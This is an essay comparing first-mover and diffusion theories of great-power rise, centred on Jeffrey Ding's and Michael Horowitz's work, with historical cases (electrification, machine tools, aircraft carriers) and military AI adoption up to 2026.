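# Technology diffusion versus first-mover dominance in international relations: Jeffrey Ding, Michael Horowitz and the case of AI

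## The older view that the leading innovator becomes the leading power

International relations scholars have long asked whether inventing a major technology first makes a country dominant, and for how long. For several decades, the usual answer was that the country that pioneers the most important new industries becomes the most productive great power and, in time, the strongest. A rival view is that the advantage goes to the country that uses a technology most widely, whoever invented it.

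Two political scientists have built theories around adoption. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz explains which armed forces adopt a new way of fighting and how that shifts the balance of military power between them. Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, studies economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), asking why some great powers got more growth than others from the same technological revolutions.

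In this debate, invention means the work that produces a first usable product. Diffusion within a country is the spread of that product through the country's own firms and offices, and diffusion between countries is its spread abroad. The two kinds of diffusion can happen at very different speeds. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021), the doctoral thesis behind Ding's book, dates the first central power stations in the United States, Germany, Britain and France to between 1882 and 1884. Yet *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) reports that steam engines still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories around 1900.

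### From the product cycle to the rise of states

The older view is called the leading-sector account. A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry built on recent inventions, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s. Robert Gilpin, a theorist of how great powers rise and decline, wrote one influential version, and Modelski and Thompson (1996) set out another in their book *Leading Sectors and World Powers*. A magazine review of Ding's book (IMF, 2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularizing the theory. Ding describes it as essentially the product life cycle applied to a national economy.

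Vernon (1966), in *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle*, assumed that firms in every advanced country had access to the same science but were not equally close to customers. Americans had on average twice the income of Western Europeans, and American labour was expensive, so producers in the United States were the first to notice that customers might pay for home washing machines or fork-lift trucks. The hope of a "monopoly windfall for the early starter" made developing such products worth the risk.

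At first the innovator has the market nearly to itself. It makes the product at home, even where labour costs more, because the design keeps changing, buyers care little about small differences in price, and the firm wants its customers and suppliers close by. As demand grows, the design settles into a standard, mass production becomes possible and cost begins to matter. Foreigners start to buy the product, and the firm exports to them as long as the cost of making one more unit at home and shipping it stays below the average cost of making the product in the foreign market.

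Once the foreign market is large enough, producing there becomes cheaper than exporting to it. The innovator builds a plant abroad, partly for fear that a local firm will do so first, and its American competitors follow. The foreign plants, with their cheaper labour, begin to supply third countries and eventually the United States. Vernon saw this sequence in office machinery, where American firms introduced and exported new products that Americans later imported. In the last stage, makers compete mainly on price and production of the most standardized goods, such as plain textiles or newsprint, can move to poorer countries, so little of the innovator's early windfall can last.

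Leading-sector theorists extended Vernon's argument from firms and products to countries and clusters of industries. In *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications*, Thompson (2014) describes how radical innovations in commerce and industry appear in one state, whose pioneers earn large profits. The profits pay for a navy that protects the home country and its trade routes, and later they make the leader a main source of credit for other countries. The new methods spread through the pioneer's economy and then to other advanced economies that can adopt them, and their effect on growth fades as they become routine. Gilpin added that the leader may miss the next round of innovation because institutions that suit one generation of technology often suit the next one badly, and groups that did well out of the old industries resist the change.

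On this account, first-mover advantage is real but temporary. Thompson dates Britain's first wave of growth, in cotton and iron, from its start-up in 1740 to the end of its fast growth in 1792, and its second, in railways and steam, to 1850. The American waves followed, with steel, chemicals and electronics until 1914, then motor vehicles, aviation and more electronics until 1973. Each wave lasts roughly half a century and each leader has two, so a leader stays in front for a century or a little more.

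Scholars found this persuasive because one mechanism explained both rise and decline, and it fitted the best-known cases: Britain rose on textiles and steam, then Germany and the United States overtook it in chemicals, electricity and steel. Unlike most theories of world politics, the theory also lent itself to measurement. In a 1990 article Thompson matched changes in the output of leading sectors, including civilian jet airframes, to the growth rates of the leading economies. Shares of world manufacturing also move in the expected direction: Britain's rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880 and then fell, and the American share peaked at 44.7% in 1953. In 2001 the political scientist Daniel Drezner wrote that great powers had become dominant through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) uses his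 sentence as the standard summary of the view.

But none of this shows that profits in the new industries caused the leading economies to rise. Ding objects that the statistical studies show leading sectors and leading economies rising together but do not trace how one produces the other. A country that uses new machinery throughout its economy will probably also have a large machinery industry, so the correlation would look much the same if the gains came from using the machinery rather than from making it. Thompson's own figures are consistent with that explanation. In his list, the fast growth of cotton and iron ends in 1792, but Britain made only 4.3% of the world's manufactures in 1800, and its share peaked about thirty years after the railway and steam wave ended. The size of Chinese and Indian manufacturing at the time explains part of the delay, but one would expect a shorter delay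 if the main gain were a quick profit from being first.

Vernon's own claim was too narrow to support a theory of great powers. He confined his hypothesis to labour-saving goods and goods for high-income buyers, and he wrote that it did not apply to industrial innovation in general. In his sequence, the innovating firm often owns the first foreign factories, so its home country can lose the production and still keep some of the profit. By 1979 he thought the hypothesis had lost some of its force because innovating firms now had subsidiaries in many countries and national markets had changed, as he explained in *The Product Cycle Hypothesis in a New International Environment*.

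### General-purpose technologies and the dynamo

In the leading-sector account, the gain comes from the industries that make a new technology. Growth economists had meanwhile begun to study the industries that use it. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the concept of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which keeps improving, has uses across most of the economy and prompts complementary inventions. Screws do not qualify, even though most industries use them, because they serve the same purpose in each one, which is to fasten things together.

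This idea depends mainly on complementary inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, quoted at length in David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), wrote that general purpose technologies open up opportunities but seldom offer finished solutions. An improvement in the electric motor makes it more rewarding for others to redesign factories around it, and much of the benefit is unavailable until they do.

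This is why the payoff can come so late. The economic historian Paul David used the dynamo, a machine that turns mechanical motion into electric current, to make this point in 1990. Engineers had dynamos fit for industrial use in the 1870s, but the large rise in American manufacturing productivity didn't come until the 1920s.

Devine describes how factories moved from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire plant. Manufacturers first used electricity in a factory in about 1883, and for years most of them just replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old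 shafts and belts. The next step was to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Firms could do without the shafts, and the heavy buildings that held them up, only once every machine had its own motor. They could then build single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order in which the work passed through them.

Few factory owners hurried to electrify because, as David and Wright explain, it was not profitable to scrap a serviceable plant built around steam or water power, and cheap electricity from large regional utilities arrived only after about 1914. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades before 1919 and by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather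 than separate inventions.

Electricity was probably not the only common cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped with the First World War, and Congress then restricted it by law. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to the general price level than a decade earlier, and employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. David and Wright think that electrification and these changes in the labor market reinforced each other. The dynamo is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose technology can take decades to raise productivity, but weaker evidence of how much of the eventual gain comes from the technology itself.

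They also worry that economists have been adding to the list of general-purpose technologies too freely. The list includes lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering, and they remark that history may not have been long enough for so many revolutions. Scholars also disagree about which industries were the leading sectors in the older theory. Thompson treats steam as a leading sector and economists treat it as a general-purpose technology, so agreeing with both that steam mattered does not settle whether Britain gained mainly by making engines or by using them.

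### A head start against faster adoption

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a technology raises productivity by 40% wherever firms use it, and countries A and B begin with economies of the same size. Country A invents the technology and starts adopting it in year 0, converting 2% of its economy each year. Country B starts in year 5 and converts 4% a year. Each country's gain is the share of its economy it has converted, multiplied by 40%.

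| Year | A: share converted | A: gain | B: share converted | B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 20% | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| 20 | 40% | 16% | 60% | 24% |
| 30 | 60% | 24% | 100% | 40% |
| 50 | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |

A gains much less from being first than B gains from converting quickly. A's lead never exceeds 4% of starting output and is gone by year 10, while B's lead reaches 16% in year 30 and lasts until A finishes converting in year 50.

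The example leaves out A's profit from selling the technology abroad, the gain that leading-sector theorists care about most. To draw level with B in year 20, A would need a payment from B of 4% of starting output. That is a large sum to earn from one technology, and if Vernon was right, imitators would have been reducing A's profit for years by then.

The result also depends on three assumptions, and changing any of them can reverse it. The first is that B can get the technology. With these adoption rates, each extra year that A keeps it from B delays the crossing point by two years, and if A could do so for 25 years, B would never move ahead. Ding thinks long exclusion is unlikely among advanced economies because their firms can quickly copy or license what others invent, even in pharmaceuticals, where patents are strongest.

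B can overtake A only if adoption is slow. If both countries converted their economies ten times as fast, A would finish in year 5, with the full 40% gain, just as B was starting with none. B would catch up halfway through year 7 but never lead. A five-year head start is short compared with the half-century that the dynamo took to spread, but it would be decisive for a technology that spread in five years.

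Finally, A's early lead must not make its later adoption faster. If the experience of the first five years allowed A to adopt at B's pace from then on, B would remain behind by 4% of starting output until the 28th year, when A would have nothing left to convert. Ding himself reports some historical evidence for this possibility. Studies of patent citations find that knowledge about general-purpose technologies tends to spill over to firms in the same region. The historians Robert Fox and Anna Guagnini also found that countries whose firms led in electrical invention found it easier to electrify at scale, because engineers in those firms learned on the job and worked closely with university laboratories.

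## Horowitz on how military innovations spread, from 2010 to AI

In the example of countries A and B, B overtook A because nothing stopped it from adopting the technology quickly once it had started. Armed forces often face obstacles to adopting technology that quickly. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how its forces recruit, train and operate. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. It deals with what states can do, and leaves open why some want an innovation more than others.

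Horowitz defines a major military innovation as a change in how leading armed forces fight, which usually takes more than new equipment. Other states begin to respond at the "demonstration point", when the first mover's actions show them roughly what the innovation can do, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

### Money and organizational change

Horowitz calls the money needed to adopt an innovation its financial intensity. This depends mostly on the cost of each unit, and he rates it lower if the technology also has civilian uses. Organizational capital is a force's capacity to change itself, which it builds through doctrine, education and training.

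Nobody can observe organizational capital directly, so Horowitz uses three indicators, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of his work. The first is how narrowly a force defines its main task, which he judges from internal documents (the US Marines define theirs more broadly than the Army does). The others are the share of its budget spent on experiments and its age, counted from the last regime change or the last major war the state lost. An old, undefeated force with a narrowly defined task should find change hardest. Horowitz estimates how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at how much the first mover had.

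The reviewer doubts the age indicator in particular, since an old organization may have survived because it was good at adapting. The reasoning could also become circular if one infers a state's capacity to adopt an innovation from its success in adopting it. Horowitz's remedy is to measure capacity just before the innovation appears.

Combining the two demands gives four sets of predictions.

| Money needed | Organizational change needed | Expected spread | Expected effect on power | Horowitz's case |
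|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slow, with few adopters | A long advantage for a state with both money and flexibility | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Mostly to states that can pay | Rich states move further ahead | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Uneven, because established organizations struggle | Newer and smaller actors can gain on older ones | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Fast and wide | A short advantage for the first mover | None |

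The theory therefore allows for first-mover advantage. If rivals need decades to copy an innovation, the first state to master it keeps its edge for decades. Horowitz expects the advantage to last longest where the organizational demands are high, presumably because a rich rival can raise its budget faster than it can retrain its officers. But by first mover he means the state that first makes the innovation work, even if another country invented the equipment.

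A state that can't adopt an innovation can look for a cheaper way to counter it, ally with a state that has adopted it, join others in balancing against one that has, or move toward neutrality.

### The aircraft carrier

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. According to Horowitz (2018) in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the Royal Navy was then the best in the world at using battleships, and it expected carrier aircraft to act as spotters for the battleships' guns. The navies of the United States and Japan, rising powers with less invested in the battleship, realized that aircraft could attack on their own. They used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare.

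Attachment to the battleship probably explains only part of Britain's failure. In 1918 the British government also put all its military aircraft under the new Royal Air Force. Naval Gazing's *Carrier Design and Organizational Structure* argues that the air force cared mainly about using air power directly and severely underfunded naval aviation, so the navy entered World War II with few and rather bad aircraft. This explanation is also organizational, but none of Horowitz's three indicators would have revealed it.

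According to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, the three navies had similar technical opportunities between the wars, but American carrier aviation was still fragile and its doctrine unsettled early in the Second World War. Officers worked out much of that doctrine in combat.

Carrier warfare then spread very slowly. A navy has to operate the ship, launch and recover its aircraft, and coordinate all this with other vessels. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China was only starting to become competent after two decades of work. Most countries never tried, either because they preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, as Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* reports, or because they sided with the United States.

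Britain therefore got little lasting advantage from its invention, while the United States has kept an advantage in carrier warfare for generations. The Yale reviewer complains that Horowitz counts a country as an adopter only if it has something close to a full American carrier group, and thinks France's smaller *Charles de Gaulle* should count as a success. By a looser standard, carrier warfare has spread further than the theory suggests.

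Battle fleets required more moderate levels of both money and organization. When Britain launched the all-big-gun battleship *Dreadnought*, it lost part of its lead because the new ship made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany started behind but gained on Britain, partly because it had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

Nuclear weapons are expensive but require comparatively little reorganization, and even a crude bomb makes a state much more powerful. Their cost at first widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else, but it has fallen as knowledge has spread and more scientists have gained nuclear experience. A state can also build up a programme gradually. Many states that could afford the bomb have relied on an American alliance instead, while North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, built the bomb. To the Yale reviewer, North Korea's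 case suggests that a state that wants an innovation badly enough will find the means, and Horowitz leaves out this role of motivation.

### The suicide-bombing test

Horowitz also tested the theory on terrorist groups' use of suicide bombing. A suicide bomb costs about $150, so the expense should not keep any group from using one. But a group has to recruit and train people who will certainly die, and it may lose experienced members. If the theory is right, young groups without settled habits should adopt the tactic more often than old ones.

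In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz began with 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006. He kept the 233 that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person, 41 of which had used suicide bombing. Older groups were less likely to have used it, even after he controlled for motive, region and links to al-Qaeda. Among religious groups, the estimated probability of using suicide bombing was between 50 and 60% for the youngest, 27% at age 15 and 15% at age 22. Age made no significant difference among other groups.

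Suicide bombing also spread through personal contact. After Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, to Lebanon in 1992, the deportees apparently trained with Hezbollah, which had run the first suicide-bombing campaign. The Provisional IRA never adopted the tactic. The group dated from 1969, had an army-like command structure and listed its members' safety among its criteria for a successful operation.

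In 2014 the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli re-examined this case in *The spread of military innovations* and concluded that it does not support the theory. They restated their main objections in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). One is that Horowitz counted every group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had disbanded long before. Two groups that each lasted a single year, founded in 1983 and 2005, would have ages of 23 and 1. His variable therefore measures how recently a group formed. That matters because 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and groups of that period may have wanted to use suicide bombing from the start.

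The Gillis also reject the assumption that every group had the same interest in the tactic. They think it appeals most to groups whose enemies are hard to hit by ordinary means. They measured this roughly by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Once they controlled for this, Horowitz's key variable had no statistically significant effect in 7 of their 9 models.

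Horowitz had anticipated part of this criticism. In the original article he considered whether suicide bombing had simply become more popular over time, and answered that the groups adopting it tended to be young even in its early years. In a reply to the Gillis that they quote, he wrote that the theory's core prediction is about the difference between groups founded before the tactic's debut in the early 1980s and groups founded after it. He also objected to their measure of incentives, because suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations, and because the vehicle data stop in 2001.

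These points about the Gillis' alternative are fair, but they do not fix the flaw in the original test. A group that formed in 1987 and lasted ten years would have seen many more suicide attacks than one that formed in 1977 and lasted as long. Even if it was just as bureaucratic, it could have been more likely to adopt the tactic because it had more examples to copy. Support for the theory therefore has to come mainly from its other cases. The Gillis accept that organizational obstacles slow military innovation in general, and have argued this about drones.

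The Gillis went further in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, which the journal International Security published in 2019. They argue that weapons have become so complex that even stolen designs don't enable a rival to match their performance. This challenges many scholars' assumption that latecomers can cheaply copy the leader's weapons, especially now that parts and information cross borders easily. Germany could imitate British battleships before the First World War, whereas China has struggled to imitate American stealth fighters. The argument supports Horowitz's view that some first-mover advantages last, but it shifts the emphasis to engineering, because a state might have the money and a flexible army and still lack the industry to build the weapon.

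### Two routes for military AI

Horowitz's 2018 article is about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one limited kind of task. In passing, he thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead in artificial general intelligence to lock in its lead. He compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it can improve many weapons but is not itself a weapon. He wrote that no military had yet used AI in a way that amounted to a military innovation, so he had to adapt his theory to a technology without a demonstration point.

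How fast military AI spreads would depend largely on where the useful systems come from. If armed forces can use much the same AI as civilian firms, it should spread quickly, because companies sell their products abroad, competitors imitate them, and some developers publish their tools, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. First-mover advantages would then shrink, and Horowitz expected countries with AI of similar quality to compete by fielding more robotic systems.

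But Horowitz wrote that the most valuable military systems might have no civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even image recognition needs extra protection in war, because an enemy will try to deceive or hack it, and parts of a system may depend on classified information. Citing the Gillis' work, he added that the difficulty of fitting algorithms into complex weapons might deter many armed forces from trying. AI of this kind would be hard to copy, and competition would centre on the United States, China and Russia.

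Computing costs could have a similar effect. An algorithm is software, but developing an advanced one takes a great deal of hardware. If only the richest companies and countries can afford that hardware, their lead will last longer. Running a finished algorithm takes much less computing power, though, so the high cost of development protects that lead only as long as others can't obtain the algorithm itself.

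However AI spreads, armed forces still have to reorganize to use it well. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a better idea of how to combine them. Horowitz expected little resistance to Project Maven, an American programme for analysing drone video with AI, because it threatened no high-status job. An air force dominated by fighter pilots would find it harder to accept swarms of cheap drones.

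Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe take the comparison with electricity further in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces broadly and after a long delay, and that it does so partly by making the economy behind them more productive. The advantage goes to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. Electricity is their main case, and no single event like Hiroshima showed other states what to copy. If AI is similar, the size of a country's pool of engineers could matter more than how early it fields its first AI weapon.

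### The evidence by late 2026

Horowitz, who has also served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense, now describes adoption as fast and widespread. In February 2026 Horowitz, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, written with Lauren Kahn, reported that armed forces worldwide were rapidly adopting AI while international cooperation floundered. He has been less confident about his own country's speed: in August 2025 he and Radha Iyengar Plumb, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, published *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*

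American practice in 2026 looks more like the commercial route. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, and according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), it used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and put together strike packages. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's commercial model Claude. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from Palantir, another private firm.

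Rivals may be able to get much of the same technology. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that they can copy the abilities of the publicly released models on which Pentagon systems rely, without breaking into those systems. Scharre (2026) thinks the spread of affordable drones and AI is already letting smaller states and armed groups do more damage to American forces.

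The evidence therefore favours fast commercial diffusion of the models themselves, but it is much weaker on whether first movers have lost their advantage. Scharre's argument rests on cheap drones as well as AI, and other evidence of spread has the same problem. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but they add that human skill, not knowledge of AI, is what has spread from war zones so far. A war against Iran, a much weaker opponent, also cannot show how long an American lead over China would last.

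A military system built around a commercial model is also harder to replace than the model. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts because the company would not loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited reports that it was struggling to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from critical systems. If the Pentagon finds it this hard to change one supplier, a rival that copies a model still has to do most of the work of building a military system around it.

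Organizational obstacles to adopting military AI have appeared roughly where Horowitz expected them. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) reports that AI plays a growing part in intelligence analysis and decision support, but that wider adoption will probably be harder, especially in physical systems such as autonomous drones. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional, not technological, and that scarcity has pushed adversaries toward choices that produce more lethal forces than Western procurement does.

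## Ding's theory and the three industrial revolutions

Horowitz asks what an armed force must change before it can use an innovation. Ding asks much the same about a whole economy, and his answer centres on ordinary engineers. He wants to explain economic power transitions, periods in which one great power sustains much faster productivity growth than its rivals and overtakes the leader. On a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that his book explains how new technology, if it drove Britain's rise, gave the country its lead in productivity, and does not offer an overall explanation of that rise.

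### How adoption produces a lead

Ding's account differs from the leading-sector one in four ways.

| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| When the main gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| How a country gets ahead | By inventing first and earning monopoly profits | By adopting more widely than its rivals |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | Across much of the economy |
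| Which institutions help | Elite research, close ties between scientists and key industries, protection of secrets | Broad engineering education, technical associations, shared standards |

If Ding is right, a country can dominate an exciting new industry for years and still fall behind.

Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the education, training and standard-setting bodies that help adoption by widening the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. Most of these engineers will never invent anything important, but factories need them to choose new machinery, adapt it to the product and keep it running. A country with a handful of brilliant inventors may still have too few people who can do this work.

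A larger pool of engineers also helps with a coordination problem. Firms that improve a technology and firms that use it need each other to invest, but neither can be sure that the other will. Suppose it costs a manufacturer 3 to develop a better motor and a mill owner 3 to refit the mill for it. Each earns 5 if both invest, but only 1 by investing alone. After costs, each would gain 2 if both invested but lose 2 by investing alone, so both may wait. If engineers become plentiful and the refit costs only 0.5, the mill owner gains by refitting whatever the manufacturer does, and the manufacturer, knowing this, invests too.

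Engineers with similar training also carry knowledge between the two kinds of firm when they change jobs. Common standards help too, because a buyer worries less about a new machine if more than one supplier makes parts that fit it.

### Dyes and machine tools, 1870 to 1914

In the second industrial revolution, Germany excelled in chemicals, the industry that leading-sector theorists admire most. It made over 85% of the world's dyestuffs in 1913, and its chemical firms drew on some of the best university scientists. Yet the United States took the lead in productivity. Ding argues that this was because machine tools spread through the American economy faster than through Germany's or Britain's.

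Machine tools are powered machines that cut and shape metal, such as lathes and milling machines. If they cut accurately enough, every copy of a part is interchangeable, and workers can assemble a product without filing each piece to fit. American armouries developed much of this method while making guns. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars later adopted it because their products, though very different, all required precisely cut metal. Ding draws on the work of the historian Nathan Rosenberg, who described how one of these industries would pay to improve a tool and the next could then use it.

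By 1907, the United States had more than twice the machine intensity (roughly, machinery in use per worker) of Britain or Germany. Its skill infrastructure also grew. The country had 6 engineering schools in 1862, when Congress began granting land to the states to fund colleges that taught the "mechanic arts", and 126 in 1917. Standards spread too. In 1864 the Philadelphia toolmaker William Sellers proposed a uniform screw thread that ordinary machinists could cut easily, and the federal government and the railways adopted it.

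Ding makes a similar argument about chemistry. German firms dominated the most advanced products, but American firms applied basic chemical processes in many more industries. American universities also began to teach chemical engineering as a separate subject, built around steps such as distillation that many industries share.

Ding also cites an estimate that the period's "great inventions", such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, account for only 29% of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1909. This is evidence against the idea that famous breakthroughs raise productivity quickly. It is weaker evidence for the importance of machine tools, since the other 71% includes every other source of growth.

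It is also doubtful that the United States overtook Britain through manufacturing. In *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (1998), the economic historian Stephen Broadberry compared the countries sector by sector and found that the United States and Germany caught up mainly by moving workers out of farming and improving in services, while their position relative to Britain in manufacturing changed much less. Machine tools may still have contributed by making farm machinery, railway equipment and typewriters cheaper, but figures on factory machinery can't show how much.

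American firms also had reasons to mechanize that were unrelated to engineering schools. Labour was expensive and the home market was enormous, so a machine that saved labour and mass-produced one product paid for itself sooner than in Europe. New engineering schools may have been a response to demand for engineers as much as a cause of the spread of machinery. Ding's explanation fits the American case well, but the case does not isolate the effect of skills.

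### Britain's iron and Japan's electronics

During the first industrial revolution, from about 1780 to 1840, cotton textiles grew rapidly and sold all over the world, which fits the leading-sector account. But British industrial output and total factor productivity began to rise steeply only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Ding argues in his thesis that Britain's advantage over its rivals came from the spread of iron, which many industries could use to build machinery, and from a larger pool of skilled mechanics. Britain had more people who could build and repair ordinary machines than France did, despite France's distinguished scientists.

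The delay is good evidence against quick monopoly profits. It is harder to credit the spread of iron instead, because Ding's thesis lists both iron and steam as candidate leading sectors. As part of his institutional explanation, Ding points to mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working people, but most of them opened in the 1820s or later, when Britain was already well ahead. Apprenticeship and informal learning in workshops probably mattered more in the early decades.

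Japan did not overtake the United States, although many Americans expected it to in the 1980s, when it led the world in consumer electronics and much of the semiconductor industry. Growth in Japan's total factor productivity fell from 2.4% a year between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2% in the 1990s. Ding's explanation is that American firms used computers across more of the economy, including services, because American universities had trained far more software engineers and computer scientists.

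This case is stronger evidence against the leading-sector account than the other two, since Japan had what a rising power needs according to that account. Defenders of the account can reply that the United States won by regaining the lead in a newer sector. By the 1990s, two American companies controlled the personal computer's main operating system and its main processor. Ding considers this argument in his thesis under the name "Wintelism", from Windows and Intel. Its weakness is that it identifies the important sector only after the winner is known.

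Slow computerization does not fully explain Japan's slump. Share and property prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and for years afterwards weak banks kept lending to failing companies. The American productivity boom that economists credit to computers began only around 1995, several years after Japan's growth had dropped. Differences in computer use may better explain why the United States pulled ahead in the late 1990s than why Japan stalled at the start of the decade.

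### The cross-country test

Ding has only three historical cases, all of them about great powers, so his book adds a statistical test on a broader set of countries. Two political scientists, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, describe this test in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable in the journal Asia Policy. The test compares countries' skill infrastructure in software engineering with how far they had computerized. Ding finds that, as his theory predicts, countries with a broader base of software engineering skills tend to use computers more.

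Independent evidence points the same way. *Cross-Country Technology Diffusion* used imports of computer equipment between 1970 and 1990 to measure adoption in a large sample of countries. Adoption was higher in countries with more human capital (education and skills). It was also higher in those with more investment and well-protected property rights, advantages that tend to accompany a skilled workforce.

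Both studies report associations, so computer use may also have encouraged countries to train more engineers. Ding's test covers only the first half of his argument, the link between skills and adoption. The evidence for the second half, that adoption produces a productivity lead large enough to change the ranking of great powers, is still the three historical cases.

### Objections and Ding's replies

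The contributors to the Asia Policy roundtable mostly admired the book, and several agreed with its shift of attention away from leading sectors. They questioned what the theory leaves out and how anyone could apply it before the outcome is known.

Drezner complains that the theory works only in retrospect, since it gives little guidance about the future unless one can tell beforehand which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding replies that forecasting is imperfect but possible. He cites Sergio Petralia, who takes the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many technical classes they fall into. A technology that appears in many classes is more likely to be general-purpose.

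Patent counts can show a technology's breadth early, which answers part of Drezner's complaint. But Ding's theory depends on how much the technology will raise productivity once firms have reorganized around it, which patent counts cannot show. Hindsight affects the historical cases too, because Ding chose iron and machine tools knowing which countries had come out ahead.

Wei and Solingen find a similar problem with Ding's treatment of institutions. They want him to specify in advance which arrangements make skill infrastructure effective, instead of inferring this from the fact that diffusion happened. Ding concedes that he does not. He says the arrangements have changed too much in form, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, though they still serve to broaden and systematize engineering knowledge.

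This reply makes the theory flexible but also harder to disprove. If any institution that broadens engineering knowledge counts, a historian can nearly always find one in the country that won. The cross-country test is a better answer than the one Ding gives in the roundtable, because it compares training with computer use in countries outside the historical cases.

Drezner also calls the argument "devoid of politics". Spreading a technology creates losers as well as winners, and its benefits may arrive decades after the politicians who funded it have left office. Ding agrees that the politics needs more study. As a starting point, he notes that policies favouring a leading sector benefit a small group, while the gains from diffusion are spread thinly over many people. He thinks decentralized systems may therefore be better at building skill infrastructure, since they can respond to changing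 demand for engineers. He cites the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, an American law to support the semiconductor industry, as a long-term investment that politicians did approve, but adds that the example counts only if the government carries them out in full.

The suggestion about dispersed benefits is plausible, and it makes Drezner's point more pressing. If the people who gain from diffusion are badly placed to lobby for it, some governments must have had other reasons to pay for engineering schools, and Ding's theory does not explain those reasons.

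Wei and Solingen's other main objection is that Ding treats diffusion as a domestic matter. A country may depend on foreign platforms, standards or suppliers that its rivals could withhold. Ding does not answer this in his reply. The older study of computer imports suggests that access to foreign technology matters as well as skills, since adoption rose both with education and with a country's openness to trade in manufactures with the rich countries of the OECD.

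David Kang, another contributor, thinks Japan was too small to catch the United States. He puts Japan's population at a third of America's, so it would have needed three times the American output per head to match America's total output. Ding puts the population at about half, which is closer to the 1990 figures. He replies that he judges great powers by economic size and efficiency together. By his account, Japan's output per head peaked in the early 1990s at around 85% of the American level, and its total output reached 71%.

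Those two percentages must come from different measures of output. A country with half the population and 85% of the output per head would produce a little over 40% as much, so the 71% probably reflects the strong yen at the time. Ding recommends a combined measure, developed by the political scientist Michael Beckley, that multiplies total output by output per head. On that measure, a country with half of America's population needs about 1.4 times America's output per head to match it, while a country with four times the population needs half. If only total output counted, which is Kang's focus, the larger country would need just a quarter.

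So Kang is right that size held Japan back, even by Ding's preferred measure of power. His objection is much weaker against Ding's claim about productivity, because a smaller country can be more productive than a larger one. Kang's other explanation, which Ding's reply does not address, is a more serious problem for Ding. Kang blames Japan's long stagnation, with growth of only 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019, on complacency and a failure to reform the economy.

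### Strong inventors and open borders

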